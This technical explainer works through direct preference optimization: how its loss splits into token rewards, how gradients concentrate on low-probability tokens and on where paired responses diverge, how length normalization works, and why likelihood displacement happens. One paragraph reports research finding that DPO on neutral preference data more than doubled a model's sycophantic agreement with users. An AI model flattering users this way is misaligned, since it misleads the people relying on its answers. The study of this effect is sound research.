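# How direct preference optimization distributes gradient and credit across tokens

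## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the question of credit

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer, the *chosen response*, relative to that of the worse one, the *rejected response*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO trains on the pairs directly, with an ordinary loss function and no separate reward model.

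Each preference label applies to a whole response, which may be several hundred words long. A language model generates the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training can change what it writes only by changing the probabilities of tokens. DPO therefore has to turn one label into several hundred adjustments. Researchers have since asked which tokens DPO adjusts most, and whether those tokens account for the preference.

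### Tokens and the probability of a response

*Tokens* are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write a response, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

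Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, which the literature calls the *policy*. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

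Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole response has probability 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Two thirds of that total comes from the middle token.

The training stages before DPO use the same sum. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe each stage by its *gradient coefficient*, the number that multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability. For pretraining on raw text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers, they give a coefficient of one at every token, whatever the token's quality. Both stages train the model to imitate text, without any answers marked as worse.

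### From a comparison to a loss

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a hidden score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and assumes that the difference between two rewards fixes the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_w$ to the rejected response $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

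Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

RLHF trains the policy to earn a high reward while it pays a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an estimate, and a policy free to go anywhere can find text that scores well and reads badly. The parameter $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so that smaller values allow larger departures. This trade-off has an exact solution:

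$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy shifts the reference probabilities towards responses with high reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so it is infeasible to compute.

DPO gets around the difficulty by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the trainable policy in place of the optimal one, and asking it to make the recorded preferences likely, gives the DPO loss for a single pair:

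$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the *log-ratio* of a response, which is positive if the response has become more likely than it was under the reference model.

### The loss as a difference of two token sums

Nothing in this formula mentions tokens, but each log-probability in it is a sum over tokens. Define the *token reward* as beta times the log of the policy's probability for a token divided by the reference model's probability for it:

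$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The *margin* $m$ is the sum of token rewards over the chosen response minus the sum over the rejected one, and the loss is a function of the margin alone:

$$m = \sum_{t \in y_w} r_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} r_t, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are normally identical. Every token reward is then zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Anything that widens the margin lowers the loss. The margin can widen because the chosen tokens become more likely or the rejected tokens become less likely. It also widens if both become less likely and the rejected ones fall further.

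The loss does not specify how the margin should be spread over the tokens. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 20. Two hundred chosen tokens could produce this difference if each were about 10% more likely than under the reference model. A single rejected token could also produce it if its probability had fallen by a factor of nearly 500 million. The second case is absurdly unrealistic, but the loss has the same value in both. If training ends up with one distribution of token rewards and not another, the cause must lie in the gradients, the data or the network.

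So far, "reward" is only a name for a term in a sum. The original derivation treats a complete response as a single action with a single reward. Splitting that reward into per-token log-ratios is an algebraic step that assumes nothing about how much credit each token deserves. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same loss from a model in which each token is a separate action. They interpret the trained policy as a Q-function, an estimate of the future reward that follows from each choice of token. Whether $r_t$ is a meaningful score for a token depends on that argument and on evidence from trained models.

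### The pairs and tests that recur

Much of the research on token-level credit uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements that *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each of about 64,000 instructions. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), this produced 255,864 responses, which GPT-4 scored for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. DPO needs pairs, and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that these are usually made by taking the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. The two responses generally come from different models that wrote independently, so they tend to differ in wording almost from the start, whatever the reason for the difference in score.

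Three tests recur, and all use a strong language model as judge. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so a model can raise this plain win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) therefore added a corrected version, which fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then computes the win rate as if that difference were zero. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the correction raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. Papers often report both win rates, and a method that improves only the plain one may just have made the model's answers longer.

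Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts filtered from crowdsourced conversations, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings. MT-Bench is older and smaller, with 80 two-turn questions, and the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10.

These tests score complete answers, so they can show that changing the token weights helped, but not that the weights emphasized the right tokens. They also measure only some of the effects of preference training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), DPO on UltraFeedback's original pairs raised a base model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 0.083 to 0.155, while its score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, fell by 0.001.

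### DPO in Olmo 3 Instruct

DPO also remains part of large training pipelines. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced Olmo 3, a family of open models (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The Instruct models, which answer without a long visible chain of reasoning, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly have checkable answers.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model for one pass over about 260,000 pairs. Only 22,303 of the prompts came from UltraFeedback. For roughly half the pairs, the team used no judge. Instead, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected response. A GPT judge ranked the responses in most of the remainder, and about 10,000 pairs covered multi-turn conversations.

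The DPO stage raised the 7B model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 43.3 and the 32B model's from 42.2 to 69.7. The 7B model's MATH score also rose, from 65.1 to 79.6, but its score on one coding test, LiveCodeBench, fell from 20.0 to 18.8. These results reflect the whole stage, including the choice of data and learning rate, so they do not isolate the effect of the loss.

Ettinger and colleagues modify the plain loss by dividing each response's sum of log-ratios by the number of tokens in that response. They set beta to 5, which would be extreme in the plain loss, but in a response of 500 tokens each log-ratio is then multiplied by 0.01. If the other response in the pair has 250 tokens, each of its log-ratios is multiplied by 0.02. Length is also a problem in the data, because GPT judges prefer longer answers and larger models write them. The team therefore removed chat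 and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens.

### One wrong word

*Credit assignment* means working out which parts of a sequence are responsible for a judgement on the whole. Suppose the prompt asks who wrote *Frankenstein* and when it came out, and the rejected response reads, "Mary Shelley published Frankenstein in 1828, at first without her name on the title page." The correct year is 1818, and the rest is true. A human reader would blame only the year, but the training example records just that the response as a whole was rejected.

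How much the pair reveals about the error depends on the chosen response. If the chosen response is the same sentence with the year corrected, the two responses share every token up to the error. Each of these tokens has the same context in both responses, so its token rewards are equal and cancel exactly in the margin. The words after the year are also the same, but their rewards generally do not cancel, because the model computes their probabilities after "1818" in one response and after "1828" in the other.

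An ordinary pair is much less helpful. The chosen response might read: "Frankenstein is by Mary Shelley. The first edition appeared anonymously in London in 1818." Nearly all the wording differs, and the model can widen the margin just as well by learning to avoid the phrase "title page" as by learning the date. One pair cannot distinguish these explanations, but many pairs might, since "title page" should turn up in good answers about as often as in bad ones and its effects should roughly average out, while false dates should be rejected more consistently. That averaging works only for features that are unrelated to the label, and the Olmo 3 team found that length is related to it.

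*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which the 7B Olmo 3 model sycophantically agrees with the user more than doubles in the DPO stage. Training only on the pairs from the large and the small Qwen model produced a higher rate than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. The paper's title describes the data as neutral, so the model seems to have learned agreement from labels that were not about agreement, which is a failure of credit. Ai2, which publishes the individual responses in its preference data, quotes the interpretability company Goodfire as saying that the instructions implicit in such a dataset "cannot be naively inspected, understood, and debugged."

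### What "a few tokens carry most of the signal" can mean

The *Frankenstein* example may suggest that a few tokens carry most of the preference signal. Papers on token-level preference training often make similar claims, but "carry most of the preference signal" can mean three different things.

The *gradient claim* is that a few tokens receive most of the gradient during training. The coefficient on each token can be derived from the loss, and in plain DPO it has the same size for every token of a pair. But the gradient it multiplies can be large for one token and close to zero for another, so testing the claim requires measuring gradients during training.

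The *reward claim* is that a few tokens receive most of the learned reward. To test it, researchers compute $r_t$ on a trained model, preferably for responses it did not train on, and compare the high and low values with an independent record of where the errors are. Rafailov and colleagues are referring to this sort of evidence when they write that DPO can perform "some type of credit assignment". "Most" must be defined because token rewards can be negative. If three tokens have rewards of 3, −2.5 and 0.5, the total is 1, and the largest reward is 300% of the total. Ranking tokens by absolute value can lead to a different conclusion than using the signed sum.

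The *sufficiency claim* is that training on a few tokens is enough. Only an experiment can settle it, by comparing a model trained on the selected tokens with one trained on all tokens and another trained on a random selection of the same size. If the random selection does as well as the chosen one, the tokens were redundant, and the method for choosing them does not explain the result.

None of the three implies another. Gradients could be spread evenly over a response and still produce concentrated rewards, because updates to ordinary words push in opposite directions in different pairs and largely cancel, while updates to errors accumulate. Rewards could be concentrated on a few tokens even if the model would have learned badly from those tokens alone. A small subset of tokens could be enough for training even if rewards are spread thinly over the whole response, provided most tokens give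 much the same training signal.

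## The gradient each token receives

Training lowers the loss by taking small steps against its gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter in the network. In DPO, the loss depends on the margin, the margin depends on the tokens' log-probabilities, and the log-probabilities depend on the parameters. The chain rule multiplies the slopes along this path. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's log-probability has the same size for every token in a pair, but opposite signs for the chosen and rejected responses. Tokens' contributions to the gradient differ in size because their log-probabilities respond differently to changes in the parameters.

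### The coefficient on each log-probability

The loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{dm} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the rejected response would be preferred under the Bradley-Terry model, given the policy's current rewards. It starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.12 when the margin $m$ reaches 2.

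Each chosen token's log-probability enters the margin with a factor of $\beta$, and each rejected token's with $-\beta$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants with zero slope. Multiplying the pieces gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -c \left[\sum_{t \in y_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_{t \in y_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

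A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of every chosen token up and that of every rejected token down, all with the same coefficient $c$. Prompt tokens have no term in either sum. Training code masks them out, which Roitman (2026) covers in the section of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* on what gets gradients.

With a beta of 0.1, the coefficient $c$ starts at 0.05 and cannot exceed 0.1, whereas supervised fine-tuning has a coefficient of one. Some variants of DPO add a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that, with a weight of one, this loss outweighs the DPO term on the chosen tokens by at least a factor of ten.

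*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the uniform factor DPO's "isotropic scaling assumption". The factor does vary between pairs, however. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) observe in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that the update is strongest on pairs that the policy ranks worse than the reference model does, and that mislabelled pairs are likely to be among them. Every token in such a pair gets the stronger update, including tokens that had nothing to do with the label.

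### From log-probabilities to logits

The log-probabilities depend on the logits through the softmax. If $z_v$ is the logit of vocabulary item $v$, the log-probability of the token that actually occurs, $y_t$, is $z_{y_t} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$. Its slope with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbb{1}[v = y_t] - \pi_\theta(v)$$

Over the whole vocabulary, these slopes form the token's one-hot vector (1 for that token and 0 for all others) minus the predicted distribution. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the same expression, multiplied by the coefficient, for the chosen response. For a chosen token, the update raises the token's own logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. For a rejected token, the signs flip, so the update lowers the token's logit and raises the others, also in proportion to their probabilities.

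Let $p$ be the probability of the token that occurs. Its own entry in the vector is $1 - p$. The other entries are the negatives of the remaining probabilities, which add up to $1 - p$ in absolute value. The L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, is therefore

$$\lVert \text{one-hot} - \pi_\theta \rVert_1 = 2(1 - p)$$

The logit gradient has a norm of 0.02 for a token with probability 0.99, 1 for a token with probability 0.5, and 1.98 for a token with probability 0.01. The norm cannot exceed 2. If four of every five tokens have probability 0.98 and the fifth has probability 0.3, the fifth accounts for about 90% of the sum of the norms.

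Papers that describe DPO as treating all tokens equally and papers that describe it as concentrating on a few can both be right, because the first description applies to log-probabilities and the second to logits. Raising the log-probability of any token in the chosen response by 0.01 reduces the loss by the same amount. But changing the logit of a token that already has a high probability barely changes its log-probability. Adding 0.1 to the logit of a token at probability 0.99 raises its log-probability by about 0.001, compared with about 0.07 for a token at probability 0.3.

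The concentration comes from $1 - p$, which measures how uncertain the policy is and has little to do with preference. It would be the same if the labels were swapped, and supervised fine-tuning distributes its logit gradient by the same rule. This rule can even work against credit assignment. In the *Frankenstein* example, the wrong year, "1828", gets a large gradient when the policy already favors the right year, but a small one when the policy gives "1828" a high probability and most needs correcting.

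### The shared opening and the first difference

So far we have considered each token separately. But DPO subtracts one response's gradients from the other's, which changes the result where the two responses overlap.

The token rewards of a shared opening cancel in the margin. Their gradients also cancel for every parameter in the network, because each appears once with $+c$ and once with $-c$. *TAB-PO* (2026), which deals with structured outputs such as JSON, concludes that the update depends only on tokens at and after the first divergence. DPO therefore doesn't directly raise the probability of a correct token in the shared opening, however low that probability is. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) reaches a matching result for a simplified model, where one step leaves the log-probabilities before the differing token unchanged. In a real network they can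 still change, because all positions share the same parameters.

At the first position where the responses differ, the context is still shared, so the predicted distribution is the same on both sides. Write $e_a$ for the one-hot vector of the chosen token and $e_b$ for that of the rejected token:

$$(e_a - \pi_\theta) - (e_b - \pi_\theta) = e_a - e_b$$

At the first token where the two responses differ, the policy's distribution cancels out of the gradient because both responses share the same prefix. The update raises the logit of the chosen token, lowers that of the rejected token by the same amount, and leaves every other logit at that position unchanged. Its L1 norm is $2c$ regardless of the two tokens' probabilities. This is the only position in a pair where the policy's confidence makes no difference, so the confident policy in the *Frankenstein* example would get a full-sized correction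 if the two responses were identical up to the year.

After the first token where the chosen and rejected responses differ, their contexts no longer match, so the gradients and token rewards of identical words may not cancel.

In this example, the chosen response is "The answer is 8." and the rejected response is "The answer is 12." Each number is a single token, and the calculation ignores the end-of-response marker. Beta is 0.1 and the margin is 0, so $c$ is 0.05. The full stop has probability 0.95 after "8" and 0.90 after "12". The logit gradient has a norm of 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 at the position where the numbers differ, 0.05 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.005 at the full stop after "8", and 0.05 × 2 × 0.10 = 0.01 at the full stop after "12". The position where the numbers differ therefore receives about 87% of the logit gradient.

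| Position | L1 norm at margin 0 | L1 norm at margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is" | 0 | 0 |
| 8 against 12 | 0.100 | 0.0238 |
| Full stop after "8" | 0.005 | 0.0012 |
| Full stop after "12" | 0.010 | 0.0024 |
| Total | 0.115 | 0.0274 |

At a margin of 2, $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.119 and $c$ is 0.0119. If the probabilities of the full stop stay fixed, every entry shrinks to about 24% of its earlier size, and the differing position's share stays at 87%. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, all of the pair's tokens receive little gradient. DPO has no mechanism for phasing out the easy tokens while it continues to train on the hard ones.

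The update also assigns credit to the full stops, although the preference was not based on punctuation. It makes the policy slightly more likely to end the sentence after "8" and slightly less likely to end it after "12".

The figure of 87% depends heavily on the example. Suppose two responses of 200 tokens each diverge at the first word and their tokens have an average probability of 0.8. The first difference still contributes $2c$, but the remaining 398 tokens contribute about $0.4c$ each, so the first difference accounts for just over 1% of the total. Pairs built from independently written answers, as in UltraFeedback, are closer to this case. Their gradient still concentrates, but on whichever tokens have low probability under the policy.

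*TAB-PO* describes a related problem called gradient dilution. In JSON outputs, the few tokens that encode the scored decision are outnumbered by brackets, field names and other scaffolding. After the two responses first diverge, the gradients from the scaffolding no longer cancel. But counting tokens probably overstates the dilution, because scaffolding is often predictable. A closing bracket with probability 0.999 has a gradient norm of $0.002c$, so it would take a thousand of them to match the gradient at the first difference.

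### From logits to parameters

Logit gradients are easy to calculate by hand, but an optimizer updates parameters. Backpropagation computes the parameter gradients by passing the logit gradient back through every layer, and each layer multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the context. Two tokens with the same probability can therefore have parameter gradients of different sizes. Parameter gradients also point in different directions, so the norm of their sum is generally not the sum of their norms. The two full stops in the example have opposing gradients from similar contexts, and their effects on the shared parameters may partly cancel.

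In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied how well the $1 - p$ pattern holds as the gradient passes back through a model's layers. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question, scores them, and gives every token of an answer the same advantage, meaning the answer's score relative to the others in its group. They first proved that the gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $1 - p$. The proof assumes that each layer scales a gradient by a factor within fixed positive limits, and these limits multiply with depth. If the factor lay between 0.9 and 1.1 in each of 28 layers, the theorem would allow the gradients of two equally probable tokens to differ nearly 400-fold. The lower limit is also doubtful at the output layer, which maps a few thousand hidden values to a much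 larger number of logits, so part of a logit gradient can vanish when it passes back through that layer.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They sorted tokens into four groups by probability $p$ and averaged the results over ten random batches. The gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1 - p$.

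They then updated the model on one group of tokens at a time. Updating only on tokens with probability below 0.25 produced nearly the same pattern of probability changes as updating on all tokens, while updating only on tokens above 0.75 produced a very different pattern. Under the full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage increased in probability, as intended. Masking the high-probability tokens altogether still significantly reduced performance on the puzzles, despite their small gradient norm.

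Much of this should apply to DPO. The softmax is the same, and like GRPO, DPO has a nearly or exactly uniform coefficient within a response. But there are differences that could change the balance:

- GRPO trains on text that the policy has just sampled, so improbable tokens are rare by construction. DPO pairs often come from other models, and improbable tokens should be more common in them.
- GRPO has a clipping rule that switches off the gradient of a token in a bad answer once its probability has fallen by a set fraction. DPO keeps pushing a rejected token down for as long as the pair has an appreciable coefficient.
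- The GRPO measurement concerns single tokens. In DPO, the shared opening cancels and the first difference has a norm that doesn't depend on confidence.

*ConfPO* (2025) tracked the gradient norms of token log-probabilities during preference optimization and found that low-confidence tokens had consistently larger norms in both chosen and rejected responses. Its evidence includes a rank correlation, which supports the ordering but not strict proportionality. *ConfPO* also suggests that high-confidence tokens carry limited preference information, but this does not follow from the norms, since the softmax would produce the same pattern even if the preference labels were random.

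### Why the rejected gradient seems to explode

The limit of 2 on each token's norm appears to contradict a common complaint about DPO. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, write that the gradient norm becomes extremely large as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. Cho and colleagues attribute "unbounded updates" to a factor of one over that probability, and Houliston and colleagues describe stronger updates for responses that are already improbable.

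Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, give the most detailed version. They differentiate the loss by the probability of each whole response, $\pi^+$ for the chosen and $\pi^-$ for the rejected, and find

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

As $\pi^-$ goes to zero with $\beta$ below one, the derivative for the rejected response goes to infinity and the derivative for the chosen response goes to zero.

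The algebra is correct, but no optimizer adjusts the probability of a response directly. The parameters come in through the identity

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The numerator on the left contains the same tiny probability as the denominator, and the two cancel. Without this cancellation, DPO could not begin. A response of 200 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of about $10^{-19}$, so one over that probability is enormous before the first step, for chosen and rejected responses alike. The gradient at the logits is a sum of $T$ token terms, each with a norm of at most $2c$, and $c$ is never larger than beta.

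Yan and colleagues extend the derivation to individual tokens in an appendix and get the same result, although their printed formulas have the token's logit where its probability should be. Chosen and rejected tokens share a common factor, so the paper concludes that their gradients are "at the same scale level" and that DPO may not cause numerical instability in generating a single token. This factor is the limit of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for large margins, so it is the coefficient $c$. It shrinks towards zero as the rejected response becomes less likely.

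The coefficient $c$ shrinks slowly as the rejected response becomes less likely. For large margins, $c$ is proportional to $(\pi^-)^\beta$ if the chosen response's probability stays fixed. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected response must become ten billion times less likely for $c$ to fall to a tenth of its value, and its tokens continue to receive gradient throughout that decline.

Chosen and rejected tokens still receive gradients of different sizes, but the difference is bounded. As training succeeds, chosen tokens become more probable and their $1 - p$ shrinks, while rejected tokens become less probable and their $1 - p$ grows towards one. A chosen token with probability 0.9 has a gradient norm of $0.2c$, and a rejected token with probability 0.01 has a norm of $1.98c$, about ten times as much. Log-probabilities also cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. The steep fall in rejected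 log-probabilities that these papers observe can come from this mild imbalance accumulating over many steps, without exploding gradients.

The experiments in *3D-Properties* fit this reading. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 models on maths preference pairs from different sources and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when both responses in each pair came from a Baichuan2 model, and fell to 26.8% when both came from elsewhere. The log-probability of the rejected responses declined most slowly with the Baichuan2 pairs. Text from an outside source tends to contain more tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, so its logit gradients are larger from the start. But the sources also differed in quality and style, so these results cannot isolate the effect of the gradient. The two settings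 also ended close together for the 33-billion-parameter model, at 47.5% and 46.6%.

### Response length

The coefficient has the same size for every token in both responses, but the responses may differ in length. If the chosen response has 500 tokens and the rejected one 250, the coefficient sizes add up to $500c$ for the chosen response and $250c$ for the rejected one. The effect on the update depends on how the token gradients align. Doubling the length would double the norm of the total gradient if the token gradients all pointed the same way, and raise it by about 41% if they were at right angles to one another. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) derives the same tendency for the norm to grow with length in reinforcement learning with one reward per response, assuming that gradients at different positions are not negatively correlated. It adds that this effect does not by itself make outputs longer.

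Length also affects how quickly a pair's gradient shrinks during training. The margin is a sum over tokens, so long responses can reach a given margin through smaller changes per token. In the earlier example, each of the 200 chosen tokens needed to become only about 10% more likely to produce a margin of 2 at a beta of 0.1. With 20 tokens, each would have to become 2.7 times as likely on average. A long pair starts with a larger total gradient, but that gradient shrinks after smaller changes in each token's probability.

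One remedy is to make the counts equal. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) draws a random sample of tokens from the longer response, as many as the shorter one contains, and computes the loss from those. The more common remedy is to divide. *SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model and defines the reward of a response as beta times its average log-probability per token. It also requires the chosen reward to exceed the rejected one by a target margin $\gamma$. From the gradients that Yan and colleagues give for this loss, the coefficients on the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected tokens have the sizes

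$$c_w = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\sigma(\gamma - m'), \qquad c_l = \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\sigma(\gamma - m')$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $m'$ is the difference between the two averaged rewards. Each response now has the same total coefficient, and a token in a short response counts for more than a token in a long one.

*SimPO* includes a test without dividing by response length. The resulting model gave the chosen response a lower reward than the rejected one when the chosen response was shorter, and its rewards correlated strongly with length. The coefficient $\sigma(-m)$ may explain this. Without a reference model, a raw sum of log-probabilities is almost always lower for a longer text. With a beta of 0.1, a chosen response of 250 tokens and a rejected one of 500, both averaging a log-probability of −0.5 per token, would have a margin of 12.5 before any training. The coefficient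 would then be about four in a million, so the pair would contribute almost no gradient. Plain DPO is less prone to this problem because it subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which starts every pair at a margin of zero.

With length normalization, the gradients on a shared opening no longer fully cancel if the two responses differ in length, because each shared token has a different coefficient in each response. In Olmo 3 Instruct's length-normalized loss, which uses a beta of 5, responses of 250 and 500 tokens have coefficients of 0.01 and 0.005 at a margin of zero, leaving each shared token with a net coefficient of 0.005. DPO then makes the opening more likely if the shorter response is the chosen one and less likely if it is the rejected one, even though the opening cannot be the reason for the label. The Olmo 3 team reduces this mismatch by limiting the length difference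 in chat pairs to 100 tokens. For responses of 400 and 500 tokens, the net coefficient is 0.00125.

Using the same divisor for both responses avoids the mismatch. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning methods that divide every token's contribution by the combined length of all responses in a group. Doing this for a preference pair would give both responses the same coefficient and restore exact cancellation, but the longer response would again have the larger total.

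## How an update on one token changes the others

The same parameters produce every token's probability in both responses, so a step that lowers the probability of a rejected token also changes the probabilities of other tokens, including those in the chosen response. DPO can therefore make the chosen response less likely, even though its gradient includes a term for raising the probability of every chosen token. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect *likelihood displacement*. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as training reduces the loss. Other responses must then gain probability, since the total is always one. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

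### The change in a whole response

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to all the parameters. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta c\,(g_w - g_l)$. If the step is small, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the step:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta c \left( \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle \right)$$

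$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta c \left( \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2 \right)$$

The squared norm measures how much a response's own gradient changes its log-probability. The inner product measures how much the other response's gradient changes it, and is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* calls this dependence *gradient entanglement*.

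Suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the two gradients is 5. In units of $\eta c$, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected log-probability by 5 − 9 = −4. Both responses become less likely, but the difference between their log-probabilities still grows by 3, so the loss falls.

To this order of approximation, that difference never shrinks, because it changes by $\eta c\,\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$. The chosen response falls only if the inner product exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$. This requires the rejected gradient to have the larger norm, because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two norms. If the labels in the example were swapped, both responses would rise, by 4 and 1. With equal norms, the chosen response could not fall and the rejected one could not rise.

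In practice, the gradient from the rejected response is often larger. The logit gradients of rejected tokens also grow as their probabilities fall, so displacement may get easier as training proceeds. These formulas describe plain gradient descent on one pair, but real training averages over many pairs and usually uses an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step.

### Pairs of tokens

Each response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so the inner product is a sum over all pairs made of one chosen and one rejected token:

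$$\langle g_w, g_l \rangle = \sum_{i \in y_w} \sum_{j \in y_l} \left\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) \right\rangle$$

Two responses of 200 tokens have 40,000 such terms. For the weights of the output layer alone, each term splits into two factors. This layer turns a *hidden state*, the vector $h$ that the network computes from the context, into logits. With $e_i$ for the one-hot vector of token $i$ and $\pi_i$ for the distribution predicted at its position, the term is

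$$\langle e_i - \pi_i,\; e_j - \pi_j \rangle \cdot \langle h_i, h_j \rangle$$

The factor on the left compares the tokens' logit gradients, and the factor on the right compares their contexts. The full stops in "The answer is 8." and "The answer is 12." are the same token in similar contexts, so their term is positive, though small if the policy already gives both a high probability. The numbers are different tokens in an identical context, so their term is negative if the policy gives both a substantial probability, and lowering the probability of "12" then helps raise that of "8".

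### Pairs that differ in one place

*A Common Pitfall* starts its proofs with single-token responses. It freezes the hidden states, trains only the output layer, and assumes the policy spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including the chosen and rejected ones. The gradients of these two tokens' log-probabilities then have an inner product of $-\lVert h \rVert^2 / M$, and each has a squared norm of $\lVert h \rVert^2 (M-1)/M$, so the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls.

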